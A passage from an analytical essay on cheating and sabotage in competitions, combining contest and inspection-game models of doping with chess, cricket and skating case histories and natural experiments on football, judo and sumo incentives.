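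Larger prizes make a clean contest harder to achieve because the cost of doping becomes a smaller share of the prize. More effective drugs also make it harder, while better tests make it easier. If tests sometimes accuse clean athletes, a penalty heavy enough to stop a weak athlete from doping may also discourage honest weak athletes from competing. Berentsen therefore proposed punishing winners more than losers, which removes much of the gain from doping without driving away athletes who rarely win.

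#### More than two athletes

Whether athletes dope also depends on how prizes vary by rank. In *The Multi-Player Performance-Enhancing Drug Game*, Haugen, Nepusz and Petróczi (2013) proved that when the prize drops by the same amount from each rank to the next and all athletes face the same expected cost, either everyone dopes or nobody does. Under other prize scales, some athletes can dope while others stay clean.

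A small calculation with their rules shows how much the prize split can affect deterrence. Suppose three equal athletes compete for a purse of 150. If the prizes are 100, 50 and 0, everyone stays clean once the expected cost of doping exceeds 50. If the winner takes all 150, a cost between 50 and 75 can leave two athletes doping, and a cost between 75 and 100 can leave one. Stopping all three takes a cost above 100, twice the threshold for the split purse.

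### When the tester has a choice

These games treat the chance of exposure as fixed. In practice someone decides whether to test, and tests cost money. *Doping, the Inspection Game, and Bayesian Monitoring* (Kirstein, 2009) models a game between one athlete and one tester. The athlete gains B from undetected doping and incurs a penalty P if tested. A test costs the tester C, and undetected doping does harm worth X. In equilibrium the tester tests with probability B/P and the athlete dopes with probability C/X.

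Neither the penalty nor the gain from doping affects how often the athlete dopes. Say doping gains the athlete 50, the penalty is 200, a test costs 5 and the harm from doping is 100. The tester tests 25% of the time and the athlete dopes 5% of the time. If the penalty doubles to 400, testing falls to 12.5% and doping stays at 5%. If the athlete doped less often than that, a test would cost more than it could be expected to save, so the tester would stop testing and the athlete would start doping again.

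The result depends on the tester being free to stop testing. If a rule fixes the testing rate in advance, the athlete stays clean as long as B is less than the testing rate times P, so a higher penalty does deter doping. Kirstein (2014), in *Doping, the Inspection Game, and Bayesian Enforcement*, finds that when tests make errors and the tester remains free to choose, nothing deters doping completely. A tester who was sure everybody was clean would attribute any positive result to error, so athletes could dope without fear.

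*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) replaces perfectly rational players with a limited number of citizens and inspectors who copy peers that did better. In its simulations, chance eventually leads either all citizens or none to commit crimes. High penalties make the crime-free outcome more likely, as do penalties only slightly larger than the gain from crime. Medium penalties make it least likely. When inspectors are extremely rare, the size of the penalty stops mattering. Whether penalties deter crime therefore depends on how people adjust to enforcement, which theory alone cannot settle.

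Athletes can help the tester catch doped rivals. *On Cheating and Whistle-Blowing* (Berentsen, Brügger and Lörtscher, 2003) models a drug so effective that a doped athlete can lose only to another doped athlete. A doped loser therefore knows that the winner cheated, and the tester can reward the loser for reporting it. The tester then tests only winners whom a loser has accused, which requires fewer tests and, if penalties are large enough, reduces doping.

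Fans and sponsors who leave after a scandal can encourage doping. *Nobody's Innocent* (Buechel, Emrich and Pohlkamp, 2016) gives an example in which an organiser who catches a doped athlete gets a payoff of 8 if the fans stay but 4 if they leave, compared with 5 for not testing. If the fans would leave, the organiser stops testing and the athletes dope. Publishing how much testing takes place makes a clean sport possible but does not guarantee it.

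Coaches may share the winnings from cheating without risking a ban. *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?* (Wu and Bayer, 2025) models teams in which an athlete and a manager both influence the decision to cheat. Shifting part of the fine to the manager makes the manager more cautious and the athlete less cautious. In theory, this reduces cheating when fines are high and can increase it when they are low, although the increase did not appear in the paper's experiment. In the same model, cheating can reduce effort on both sides by making the result less uncertain. If cheating makes one athlete's effort three times as effective and the other athlete stays clean, both exert a quarter less effort than in an even contest.

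### The outside action is already on the menu

All of these models assume that contestants already know which actions are available to them. Harbring and Irlenbusch's workers choose a number for sabotage just as they choose one for effort. Berentsen explicitly assumes that athletes have already learned from experience and from their doctors which substances work and in what quantities, so shortly before the contest they decide only whether to take them. In the terms used earlier, sabotage and doping are already among the considered actions. The models explain how much a contestant uses such an action, but not how anyone discovers it.

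Discovery probably responds to incentives too. Berentsen mentions Bird and Wagner's argument that a list of banned drugs gives people a strong reason to develop new ones not on it. A larger prize would presumably lead people to search more for such drugs, but none of these equations includes that search.

The equations also don't easily explain why some contestants do no sabotage. In the three-worker model, sabotage costs s²/20, so the first small amount costs almost nothing and the model predicts some sabotage at any positive spread. People who do none may object to it or may never have thought of it, and a larger prize is more likely to sway those who object than those who never thought of it.

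## Case histories: playing conditions, intimidation and attacks on rivals

Contest models assume that sabotage is one of the contestant's options. Case histories can show how it became an option, who proposed it and how officials reacted. The five cases in this section range from a complaint about film cameras to an assault with a metal baton. Three come from world chess championships, where players have argued over the lighting, the seating and the toilets.

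### Reykjavik, 1972

Boris Spassky of the Soviet Union defended the world chess title against the American Bobby Fischer in a match of up to 24 games, with a point for a win and half a point for a draw. Soviet players had held the title for 24 years, and newspapers treated the match as a Cold War battle. The original purse was $125,000, with five-eighths for the winner, a prize spread of $31,250 between winner and loser.

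Fischer started making demands before the match began. He wanted each player to get 30% of the box-office receipts, on top of the purse and the agreed share of television and film income, and he missed the opening ceremony on 1 July. Max Euwe, the president of FIDE, postponed the match by two days and later signed a statement admitting that the postponement broke FIDE's rules. Jim Slater, a British banker, then doubled the purse, which also doubled the gap between the winner's and loser's prizes. Henry Kissinger, the US national security adviser, telephoned Fischer to persuade him to play. Spassky asked FIDE to make Fischer forfeit the first game, but dropped the demand after Fischer apologised in writing.

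Fischer lost game 1 after letting Spassky trap a bishop, and told his assistant that the cameras had distracted him into playing too quickly. The organisers moved the cameras to where they believed nobody would see or hear them. Fischer wanted them gone altogether and stayed away from game 2. When his clock had been running for half an hour, the man in charge of the filming agreed to remove the cameras for that game. Fischer then insisted on getting the lost time back, but the arbiter, Lothar Schmid, refused. After an hour Schmid awarded the game to Spassky, who now led 2–0. The match committee rejected Fischer's protest because it missed the deadline of six hours after the end of the game.

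Schmid next appealed to Spassky "as a sportsman" to play game 3 in a small backstage room, without cameras or spectators. Spassky agreed for that game only. Fischer won, beating Spassky for the first time in any competition, and went on to take the match 12½–8½.

After game 17, with Spassky behind 7–10, the Soviet delegation alleged that the Americans might be using electronic devices or chemicals to impair his play, and asked for radiation measurements in the hall. Icelandic investigators examined the chairs and the lighting. They found two dead flies in a light fitting but no device.

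### Baguio, 1978

Anatoly Karpov, the Soviet champion, met Viktor Korchnoi in the Philippines. Korchnoi had defected from the Soviet Union two years earlier and was stateless, and his wife and son were still there. The purse was more than half a million dollars. The first player to win six games would take the title, and draws did not count.

During game 2, with the score level, Karpov's team sent him a blueberry yogurt he hadn't asked for. Korchnoi's team protested that the delivery could be a coded message, since the choice of food and its timing might tell a player whether to accept a draw. They later described the protest as a parody of earlier complaints, but the officials took it seriously and specified which refreshments the players could receive and when.

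Karpov's delegation included Vladimir Zukhar, a Soviet psychologist and hypnotherapist whom Korchnoi's side called a parapsychologist. Zukhar sat near the front of the audience and stared at Korchnoi during play. Korchnoi, who complained that Zukhar was trying to hypnotise him, wore mirrored glasses that could reflect the stare and the stage lights back across the hall. Karpov's side objected to the glasses. The two sides also argued about flags on the table, and the organisers X-rayed the chairs.

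After game 17, Korchnoi was 4–1 down and threatened to leave unless the organisers put a screen between the players and the audience. Under a compromise, Zukhar moved back among the Soviet delegation and Korchnoi gave up the glasses. Korchnoi then recruited two members of Ananda Marga, a spiritual movement, to teach him meditation. A court had recently convicted both of trying to murder an Indian diplomat, and they were out on bail. When they appeared at the match, the Soviet delegation protested.

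Karpov won four of the five decisive games up to game 17, and Korchnoi won four of the next five. Karpov then won game 32, and with it the match, 6–5. Korchnoi's recovery after game 17 fits his belief that Zukhar had been harming his play, but it fits other explanations equally well, including luck, the meditation and Karpov's growing exhaustion. Ten decisive games are too few to choose between them. Staring can harm a player's results even if it has no hypnotic power, because an evening spent writing protests about it leaves less time to prepare.

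The facts about the yogurt, the glasses and the seating are well established, but the Soviet state's covert role is less certain. Material that a former KGB archivist brought to Britain led to the allegation that the agency assembled eighteen foreign-intelligence officers to help defeat Korchnoi.

### Elista, 2006

The organisers of the match in Elista, in southern Russia, wanted to end a 13-year split in the world chess title. Veselin Topalov of Bulgaria held FIDE's version and Vladimir Kramnik of Russia held the rival "classical" one. They would share $1 million equally whoever won. The winner would become undisputed champion and play in the next year's championship, which the loser would miss.

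Each player had a private rest room with a toilet attached. Cameras covered the rest rooms but not the toilets. Topalov lost the first two games after missing good chances in both. The next day his manager, Silvio Danailov, began studying the rest-room recordings with Bulgarian technical experts. Members of the match's Appeals Committee had asked for this viewing, according to a statement by the chief organiser that FIDE's Ethics Commission included in its 2007 judgment on the affair.

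Danailov complained by letter on 28 September, a rest day, when Kramnik was leading 3–1. *What the…* (Doggers, 2006) reproduced the letter. Danailov wrote that Kramnik went to the bathroom more than 50 times a game and Topalov four times. He demanded that the organisers close the rest rooms, have an assistant arbiter escort players to a public toilet, and show the recordings to journalists. If the organisers had not solved the problem by ten the next morning, he would "seriously reconsider" Topalov's participation.

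The committee's own viewing did not support the number. One member, Georgios Makropoulos, told reporters that the only complete recording, from game 3, showed 18 visits. In 2007 Danailov himself gave a lower figure, telling the Ethics Commission that Kramnik had made 40 to 50 visits during the first two games combined. In *Decision of the Appeals Committee to the appeal of Mr. Danailov*, Makropoulos, Vega and Azmaiparashvili wrote that the complaint exaggerated, and that the unusual number of visits did not by itself justify any conclusion. They closed the two private toilets anyway, opened one for both players to share, and returned the $5,000 appeal fee.

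Later that day, in *To the Organizing Committee of the match Topalov vs Kramnik*, Danailov (2006) repeated the demand for escorts, asked for controllers inside the rest rooms, and announced that Topalov would stop shaking Kramnik's hand.

Kramnik refused to play game 5 without his own toilet. He lay on a couch in his rest room while Topalov sat at the board, and after an hour the arbiter gave Topalov the point. In an open letter, *Elista 2006*, Kramnik (2006) argued through his manager that the rules required a protest within two hours of play, so the committee should have rejected a complaint made on a rest day. He offered to let officials seal the toilets and inspect them before and after every game. His own side also made a procedural mistake by not lodging a protest before he forfeited.

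FIDE's president, Kirsan Ilyumzhinov, returned from a meeting with Vladimir Putin to rescue the match. The private toilets reopened and new members joined the Appeals Committee. In *Kirsan again match continues*, Doggers (2006) reported that play would resume under the settlement with the score at 3–2. Kramnik continued under protest and scored 6–5 in the eleven ordinary games the two men played. The forfeit, an administrative decision, made the score 6–6 and came close to changing the champion by forcing a tie-break, which Kramnik won.

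Nobody has proved that Kramnik cheated. An inspection on 1 October found a network cable above the ceiling of his toilet, and ChessBase's *The Cables of Elista* (2007) published Danailov's photographs of it along with the inspection report, which both Danailov and the officials had signed. According to the report, the room met all conditions for further use. Two members of the Appeals Committee told ChessBase that the players had swapped rest rooms after every game until game 5, so Topalov had presumably used the same toilet. Computer help should also have prevented Kramnik's blunder in game 2, when, as The Moscow Times' *Chess Kings in Toilet Standoff* pointed out, he allowed a quick checkmate that Topalov failed to see.

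On 4 October Danailov issued a press release that compared Kramnik's moves with the recommendations of a chess program. The Ethics Commission later treated it as an indirect and unsupported accusation of cheating. ChessBase's *FIDE Ethics Commission rules on Short and Topalov/Danailov* (2007) reported that the commission severely reprimanded Topalov, who had also accused Kramnik in a newspaper interview, and reprimanded and warned Danailov. Kramnik's side had also alleged a deliberate strategy to upset him during the match. The commission dismissed that charge because the match contracts had assigned such questions to other bodies, so it never decided whether the strategy existed, and by then the organisers had destroyed the tapes.

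### Bodyline, 1932–33

England's cricketers went to Australia in 1932 to win back the Ashes, the trophy the two countries compete for. Their main obstacle was the batsman Don Bradman, who had scored 974 runs at an average of 139 in the previous series, in 1930. A very good batsman averages about 50. There was no large prize for winning, and England's captain, Douglas Jardine, was an amateur.

Jardine responded with a tactic that broke no law of cricket. He had his fast bowlers, above all Harold Larwood, pitch the ball short so that it rose at the batsman's ribs and head, with a ring of fielders close by on the leg side. A batsman without a helmet had to duck, take the blow, or fend the ball off and risk an easy catch. English players had noticed in 1930 that Bradman seemed uncomfortable against rising balls, and Jardine discussed the plan with Larwood before the tour.

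The series stood at 1–1 when the third match began in Adelaide. A ball from Larwood hit the Australian captain, Bill Woodfull, over the heart. Jardine then moved the fielders into the Bodyline positions for Larwood's next over to Woodfull, in front of a furious crowd. Two days later another ball from Larwood fractured Bert Oldfield's skull, although the field was conventional at the time and Oldfield did not blame Larwood.

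The Australian board called the bowling "unsportsmanlike" in a cable to the Marylebone Cricket Club (MCC), which ran English cricket and was responsible for the laws of the game. The MCC resented the word and offered to call off the rest of the tour. Cancellation would have cost the Australian board a lot of money, and it soon replied that it did not question the English team's sportsmanship. England kept using the tactic and won the series 4–1, with Bradman averaging 57.

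English opinion shifted in 1933, when West Indian fast bowlers used the same method against English batsmen and spectators in England could see it. The MCC then condemned direct attacks on the batsman as unfair and required umpires to stop them. A 1957 rule change allowed no more than two fielders behind the batsman on the leg side, where Jardine had massed his catchers. The lawmakers meant this mainly to discourage dull defensive bowling, but it also made the Bodyline field illegal.

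People dispute the intent behind the plan, not the plan itself or its effect on Bradman. Jardine and Larwood maintained that they wanted to restrict scoring and take wickets, never to injure anyone. But their tactic worked through the threat of injury, because a batsman who felt safe would have had no reason to play the ball so awkwardly.

### The attack on Nancy Kerrigan, 1994

On 6 January 1994 a man struck the American figure skater Nancy Kerrigan above the right knee with a telescopic baton as she left a practice session in Detroit. Kerrigan, the reigning US champion, had to withdraw from that week's national championships, which were also the trials for two places at the Winter Olympics. Tonya Harding, who had finished fourth the year before, won the championships. An Olympic medal could earn a skater millions of dollars from endorsements and professional shows.

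Harding's former husband, Jeff Gillooly, and her bodyguard, Shawn Eckardt, had hired the attacker and a getaway driver for a few thousand dollars. The plot was exposed within days, partly because Eckardt had told an acquaintance about it. All four men pleaded guilty to charges arising from the attack.

Harding's own role is only partly established. She pleaded guilty to conspiring to hinder the prosecution and received probation and a fine, but she denied helping to plan the assault. Gillooly, who was cooperating with prosecutors under a plea agreement, said she had approved it. After a hearing, the US figure skating federation concluded she had known about the attack in advance, stripped her of the title and banned her for life. A disciplinary panel can reach such a finding on weaker proof than a criminal court requires.

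The officials had given Kerrigan an Olympic place even though she had missed the trials. The US Olympic Committee considered removing Harding from the team, but let her compete after she sued. Kerrigan recovered in time to win the silver medal, and Harding finished eighth.

### Who acts outside the game?

| Case | Score when the conduct began | What the competitor's side acted on | What remains disputed | How officials responded |
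|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reykjavik | 0–0, before play | Money, dates, cameras, the room | Whether Fischer meant to unsettle Spassky | Gave way on dates and the room, upheld the forfeit |
| Baguio | 0–0 | The opponent's nerves | Whether the staring had any effect; the KGB's part | Regulated food and seating |
| Elista | 0–2 when the study of the tapes began; 1–3 at the complaint | Officials, the press, the opponent's toilet | Whether Topalov's team believed the accusation | Closed the toilets, then reopened them; later reprimands |
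| Bodyline | Before the series | Batsmen's bodies | Whether injury was part of the aim | Gave way during the tour, later changed the laws |
| Kerrigan | Before the trials | The rival's knee | Whether Harding knew beforehand | Criminal convictions, lifetime ban |

The common guess that competitors act outside the game when they are losing fits only some of these cases. It fits Elista and the Soviet complaint in Reykjavik, which came when Spassky was three points down. The other conduct began when the score was level or before there was any score. Fischer was also the favourite, with a 125-point rating lead over Spassky. Under the standard formula, a player with that lead is expected to score about two-thirds of the points.

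A weaker version of the guess, that people act outside the game when they expect ordinary play to fail, fits the cases better. England had good reason to expect that against Bradman, and Harding's associates could reasonably fear that Kerrigan would beat her. Berentsen's model of doping only partly supports this version, because in the model the favourite sometimes dopes more often than the underdog. Fischer's case is hard to reconcile with any version of the idea. He had lost three and drawn two of his earlier games against Spassky, so he may have been less confident than his rating warranted, but that is speculation.

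Another difficulty with explaining the accusation by the score is that losing could produce sincere suspicion as easily as a cynical complaint. A losing player looks for reasons. Topalov had the higher rating in Elista and had stood well in both the games he lost, so he may have thought a hidden cause more likely than two lapses of his own. We could not tell from a link between the score and the accusation whether he was sincere.

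The size of the stakes explains less than one might expect, because everyone in these contests had a great deal at stake. Fischer and Spassky were playing for the same title and purse. If anything, Spassky was under heavier pressure from his government, and he was the one who made concessions. The money was split evenly in Elista, and Jardine had no significant prize to win, so a cash difference between winning and losing is clearly not necessary for outside action. In the models, a title, a national cause or future income can replace the cash difference, but the prediction then becomes hard to check. The famous cases can't show whether bigger stakes lead to more outside action, because they include no similar matches played for smaller stakes.

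The idea that competitors demand more when they know the officials will give in has the best support among the chess cases. Euwe broke FIDE's rules to accommodate Fischer before the first game, and Fischer kept making demands. The Elista committee let Danailov's experts study the tapes, then granted part of a request it had called exaggerated. Danailov sent another letter the same day asking for more. Kramnik's refusal to play also worked in the end, since he regained the use of his toilet, although he did not get back the point he had lost.

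In each of these disputes someone could threaten to leave. A match between two players can't continue if one goes home, and organisers who have sold the tickets and the film rights would lose heavily. The MCC had similar leverage over the Australian board when it offered to cancel the tour. Such a threat works if the other side believes it, whatever the merits of the complaint, and a player's anger and plane ticket make it easy to believe.

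Lenient officials are only part of the explanation, however. Schmid held firm over game 2, and Fischer still would not come to the board. The men who attacked Kerrigan were relying on secrecy, so the skating federation's flexibility made no difference to them. Since a hidden attack depends on a chance of escaping detection, weak officials seem to matter most for open demands, which only officials can grant.

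The cases also show where new options come from, which the models leave out. Jardine's plan grew out of a weakness that players had noticed in Bradman. In Elista the organisers had put cameras in the rest rooms to prevent cheating, and Danailov based his complaint on the number of Kramnik's visits, which he could hardly have counted without the recordings. The new option came from an ordinary search for an advantage in the first case and from an ordinary safeguard in the second.

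### Grievance or calculation?

It is unclear whether Fischer meant to unnerve Spassky. Some commentators at the time thought he had planned his demands and disappearances for that purpose. Karpov later speculated that even the forfeited game was a masterstroke, which sacrificed a point to destroy Spassky's composure. Fischer scored 6½ points from the next eight games, which makes this somewhat more plausible.

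But it would have been a terrible plan, because Fischer gave away a full point when he was already behind, in a match where a 12–12 tie would leave Spassky champion. Removing the cameras also threatened film income that Fischer had a share in. He had booked seats on all three flights that could take him back to New York, and he had to be talked out of leaving. Friðrik Ólafsson, an Icelandic grandmaster and a friend, found him "not very coherent" that day and convinced that the Icelandic federation was a communist front.

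Fischer's behaviour three years later is even better evidence that he was sincere. He was due to defend the title against Karpov in 1975 and demanded changes to the format. When FIDE would not accept all of them, he gave up the championship without playing a game. Someone who made demands only to win would have dropped them at that point. Fischer probably meant most of what he said about the conditions, and his sincerity probably made the pressure more effective. He may also have noticed this effect, in which case his motives were mixed.

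Danailov's complaint looks more calculated. Escorts to the toilet would at least have addressed a real gap in the surveillance. Giving the tapes to journalists would not have, since the arbiters could already watch them, and refusing to shake hands does nothing to prevent cheating. The inflated count also makes the complaint look calculated. But he kept to the same story after the match. In an interview with Komarov (2006), *Danailov*, he argued that a man who only wanted room to walk would not close the toilet door behind him every time. That is a reasonable but weak ground for suspicion.

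The player and the manager may have had different motives. Topalov told the Ethics Commission that people on his team whom he trusted absolutely had said Kramnik was very probably getting help, and that the complaints expressed genuine concern. The commission thought he was sincere and found no clear evidence that he had approved the press release about the chess program. If a manager passes on only the alarming evidence, a player can act in good faith on a suspicion the manager has encouraged. Harding's case is much more serious but raises the same question, since the people around an athlete can act for the athlete's benefit with or without being told to.

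Kramnik himself later accused other players of cheating. In July 2026 FIDE announced that its Ethics and Disciplinary Commission had banned him for two years, with the second year suspended, over a long series of public statements about other players, including the grandmasters David Navara and the late Daniel Naroditsky. The charges in FIDE's *Decision Case 12 2025 Final* (2026) include making "reckless or manifestly unfounded" accusations of cheating. The commission found him responsible for bullying and unjustified accusations, among other things, but dismissed charges concerning integrity and honesty. It also declined to rule on whether his method of detecting cheats was valid, because he had not fully disclosed it.

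In both 2007 and 2026, FIDE punished a player for how he made an accusation in public, and did not have to decide whether he believed the accusation. This is a sensible rule for an organiser, because belief is hard to establish and a groundless accusation can hurt its target just as much when it is sincere.

### Competitors who held back

Spassky had several ways to keep his title without playing for it. When Fischer failed to appear for the opening, Sergei Pavlov, the head of Soviet sport, told Spassky that he was entitled to refuse the match and pressed him to return to Moscow. Spassky declined, although he called Fischer's conduct outrageous. Later, when he led 2–0 and Fischer was about to leave, the agreed conditions allowed Spassky to insist on playing game 3 in the hall, but he played it in the back room instead. After losing game 6, he joined the audience in applauding Fischer.

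This looks very like Suits's lusory attitude. Spassky would have kept the title if Fischer had flown home, but he apparently wanted to win it at chess. His conduct was not faultless. He had asked for a forfeit before the first game and kept the point from the second, and his delegation made the allegations about chemicals and electronics. The chess writers Pal Benko and Burt Hochberg considered agreeing to play in the back room a psychological mistake. It is hard to say how much it hurt him, since Fischer was the stronger player on recent form and would probably have won many games anywhere.

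Some of the cricketers also showed restraint. Gubby Allen, one of England's fast bowlers, refused to bowl Bodyline and kept his place in the team. The Nawab of Pataudi refused to stand in the ring of close fielders, and Jardine dropped him after the second match, even though he had scored a century in the first. Woodfull rejected calls for Australia to retaliate in kind. These men understood the tactic and knew that the laws allowed it, but they objected on grounds of sportsmanship or safety and were willing to accept a disadvantage. Of the four conditions for an outside action, they had the ability and the knowledge, but either a different goal or a norm stopped them.

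### Why the cases give no rate

All five contests are famous because something went wrong in them, so they do not show how often competitors act outside the game. If competitors did so five times in a thousand major contests and every incident became notorious, a historian collecting notorious cases would find five. The historian would also find five if competitors did so three hundred times and reporters wrote about only the five strangest incidents.

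Secrecy also biases these case histories, because hidden methods that succeeded are the least likely to appear in them. Bodyline took place in front of tens of thousands of people, and Danailov addressed his letter to all mass media. The plot against Kerrigan came to light because the conspirators were careless. A better-organised attack might have passed for the act of a deranged stranger and never been listed as sabotage by a rival. The known cases therefore probably make concealment look clumsier than it is.

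Most claims about motive in these cases come from people who had a reason to prefer one version of events, though none of them need be lying. Karpov, who explained Fischer's forfeit as a masterstroke, succeeded him as world champion. Michael Stean, who called Baguio "the dirtiest chess match in history", was Korchnoi's assistant there. Danailov told the Bulgarian newspaper *Standart*, in an interview that ChessBase quoted, that people in Elista had threatened him and offered him money to give up the free point, but his only support for this is his own word. Gillooly had a plea agreement to protect.

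Accounts can differ even on simple facts. The Mail & Guardian reported that the whole Appeals Committee in Elista had resigned, while FIDE's judgment records that only two of its three members did. The error is minor, but it suggests caution about details that only one witness has reported, such as what a player said in a hotel room.

A single well-documented case is enough to prove that something can happen. The Elista match proves that a complaint about toilets can produce a free point in a world championship, and the documents are good enough to trace the steps from the tapes to the forfeit. But one case can't establish how often competitors do such things, or whether a larger prize makes them do it more. To answer those questions, a researcher would have to start from a complete list of matches, drawn up without regard to which ones had ended in scandal.

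## Natural experiments: what happened when the incentives changed

Sports leagues record every match, including those without a scandal, so researchers can count offences before and after a league changes a rule or a reward. It is hard to work out how players would have behaved without the change, because squads, styles of play and referees also vary from season to season.

### Three points for a win

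Football leagues used to give two points for a win and one for a draw. England began giving three points for a win in 1981, and most other countries followed in the mid-1990s, hoping for more attacking play. Reade and van Ours (2024), in *Consumer Perceptions Matter*, explain that under the old system two draws earned as much as a win and a defeat, which suited visiting teams that only wanted to defend.

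Suppose a team is level late in a match and can launch an all-out attack that will end in either a win or a defeat. With two points for a win and one for a draw, the attack is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above one in two. With three points for a win, it is worthwhile if the chance is above one in three. But the change also doubles what a leading team loses by conceding an equaliser, from one point to two. The leading team therefore has more reason to stop its opponent, legally or by fouling, as contest theory predicts when the gap between prizes grows.

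Garicano and Palacios-Huerta (2005), in *Sabotage in Tournaments: Making the Beautiful Game a Bit Less Beautiful*, tested both effects in Spain, where a win became worth three points in 1995. They compared league matches with the same teams' matches in a separate tournament whose rewards had not changed. If, hypothetically, fouls per match rose by three in the league and by one in the other tournament, they would attribute a rise of two to the extra point and the rest to general changes in how people played.

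Teams attacked more, with more shots at goal and more corners, but they also committed more fouls and received more yellow cards (formal warnings), according to Palacios-Huerta's later summary of the work. Goals did not increase. Teams that were ahead brought on more defenders, scored less and allowed their opponents fewer attempts. The public apparently disliked the result, since attendance suffered and the teams that fouled most drew smaller crowds at away games.

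This is the best-controlled of the football studies because it uses the other tournament as a comparison, but the change in incentives may have affected that tournament too. If a league win became more valuable, a team might have left its best players out of matches in the other tournament to rest them, which would change conduct there.

del Corral, Prieto-Rodríguez and Simmons (2010), in *The Effect of Incentives on Sabotage*, raise another problem. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta compared the 1994/95 season with 1998/99, to give teams time to adjust, and by then football's rules had also become stricter about tackles from behind. The comparison group should remove much of that effect, provided referees enforced the new rule equally in both tournaments.

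del Corral and colleagues instead compared 1994/95 with the very next season, when most of the teams and players were the same and no other rule had changed. They studied red cards, which remove a player for the rest of the match and so cost a team much more than yellow ones. Referees' reports gave the minute of each dismissal, which allowed them to work out who was winning at the time.

| Position of the dismissed player's team | Dismissals per match, 1994/95 (two points for a win) | Dismissals per match, 1995/96 (three points for a win) |
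|---|---|---|
| Losing | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Level | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Winning | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| All | 0.39 | 0.45 |

These averages could mislead if teams spent more time in front in one season than in the other, so the paper also estimates each team's chance of a dismissal in each minute, allowing for the score, the time, the referee and the teams. Compared with a team that was level, a leading team was 0.05 percentage points less likely to have a player dismissed in a given minute in 1994/95, and 0.04 points more likely in 1995/96. Over half an hour in the lead, the change between seasons adds up to nearly three percentage points. Trailing teams became less likely to have a player dismissed, perhaps because a draw was now worth less relative to a win. The two changes largely cancelled out, so a study that ignored the score would have found no significant effect.

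The main weakness is that the paper has no comparison group and covers only one season on each side of the change. The numbers are also small. The averages imply about 27 dismissals from leading teams in the 380 matches of the first season and 60 in the 462 matches of the second. A rough calculation that treats dismissals as independent suggests that chance would rarely produce such a rise, but it can't rule out some other difference between the two seasons as the cause. The paper's significance tests are less reliable than they look because they treat each season as one cluster of related matches, and that method needs far more than two clusters.

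Elsewhere the evidence on attacking play is mixed. Reade and van Ours cite a comparison of English football in the decades before and after 1981, which found that goals rose only from 2.5 to 2.6 a match. del Corral and colleagues cite a Portuguese study in which favourites scored more after the change, while underdogs defended more and scored less.

Reade and van Ours examined a variant used in England's fifth tier, which between 1983 and 1986 gave three points for an away win but only two for a home win, apparently to reduce home advantage. They compared results across 3,532 matches in eight seasons. Home teams won 46% of matches under the scheme and 50% in the two seasons before it, a difference small enough to be chance. They counted goals and results but not fouls, so they may have missed an effect like the one in Spain, where fouls changed but goals did not.

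### A free offence in judo

A 2009 reform in judo changed the penalty for an offence, whereas the football reform had changed the reward for winning. Judo referees give a penalty called a shido for minor infringements, such as bending back an opponent's finger to break a grip, stepping outside the contest area or refusing to attack. Before the reform, a fighter's first shido gave the opponent a koka, the smallest score. The International Judo Federation then abolished the koka, and the first shido became a warning that gave the opponent no score. The total penalty for two, three or four shido stayed the same, and a fighter with four still lost the fight.

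Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter (2012), in *Sabotage in tournaments: Evidence from a natural experiment*, compared all 1,422 fights at the 2007 and 2009 world championships, the last under the old rules and the first under the new ones. The average number of shido per fighter rose from 0.46 to 0.99. The share of fighters with none fell from 66% to 42%, and the first shido came about half a minute earlier. Shido decided 11% of fights in 2007 and 17% in 2009.

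These effects are large, but part of the pattern is puzzling. If fighters had only taken the first shido, which no longer gave the opponent a score, more of them would have finished with exactly one. That share rose only from 24% to 27%, while the share with two or more tripled, from 10% to 30%. Yet the penalty for a second shido had become slightly harsher, because it now took the opponent from nothing to a yuko instead of from a koka, the next score down, to a yuko. Balafoutas and colleagues suggest that fighters used the unpunished first shido early and then picked up more as the fight went on.

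Their study has no comparison group either. They did find that shido had been falling at championships between 2003 and 2007, so the jump in 2009 did not continue an existing trend. But abolishing the koka also meant that weak throws no longer scored. Fighters may have attacked less as a result, and referees penalise inactivity with a shido. Some of the increase could come from this lost reward for attacking rather than from the free offence.

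In the judo data, fighters committed more shido against highly ranked opponents, and lower-ranked fighters committed slightly more than higher-ranked ones. This fits the prediction that competitors sabotage their strongest rivals most, although strong opponents can also draw shido by forcing weaker fighters to defend.

### Switching to a cheaper offence

Punishing one offence more severely can push players towards another. In 1998 football made a dangerous tackle from behind punishable by dismissal. Robert Witt studied the English Premier League in *Do Players React to Sanction Changes?* (2005). According to del Corral and colleagues, he found that cautions, the punishment for lesser offences, rose after the change, but dismissals did not.

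If players had kept making the same tackles and referees had applied the new rule, dismissals should have gone up. One explanation for why they did not is that players gave up the tackle from behind and stopped opponents in ways that earned only a yellow card. In that case the reform may have protected players' legs without reducing foul play overall. The other explanation is that players tackled as before and referees, reluctant to send so many of them off, showed a yellow card where the new rule required a red. The totals alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Someone would have to watch recordings from both periods and classify the tackles without regard to the referee's decision.

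Adding referees also raises the expected penalty for an offence, by making detection more likely. According to Palacios-Huerta's account, McCormick and Tollison found that foul calls fell by more than 30% when a college basketball conference added a third referee in 1978. Three referees should catch a larger share of fouls than two, so the number of fouls players committed probably fell by even more.

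In ice hockey, by contrast, studies of games with an extra referee found no fall in recorded fouls. Players may still have committed fewer fouls, because a second referee could catch some that one would miss. If one referee caught 50% of fouls and two caught 60%, the same number of calls would mean that players had committed about a sixth fewer fouls.

### Handicaps and thresholds

Organisers can change incentives by making a contest closer, even if the prize and penalties stay the same. In a handicap horse race, the better horses carry more weight so that the field is more evenly matched. In *The Hidden Perils of Affirmative Action*, Alasdair Brown and Subhasish Chowdhury compared British handicaps with other races and found more sabotage in the handicaps. In an even field, a small act of interference is more likely to change who wins. Similarly, the Spanish football data show fewer dismissals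 when one team was several goals ahead.

The horse-racing comparison is between types of race, not between races before and after a reform, and handicaps may differ from other races in other relevant ways. Horses that run close together can also bump each other by accident, so some of any increase in interference may not be deliberate.

Sumo shows how a reward schedule can lead rivals to cooperate. A top-level wrestler has 15 bouts in a tournament and normally needs eight wins to rise in the rankings, which determine pay and privileges. With seven, he normally falls. In *Winning Isn't Everything* (2002), Mark Duggan and Steven Levitt calculated that the eighth win was worth about eleven places, roughly four times as much as a typical win. A wrestler with seven wins and seven losses on the last day therefore has much more to gain from winning than an opponent who already has eight wins. Both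 can gain if the opponent loses on purpose in return for a later favour.

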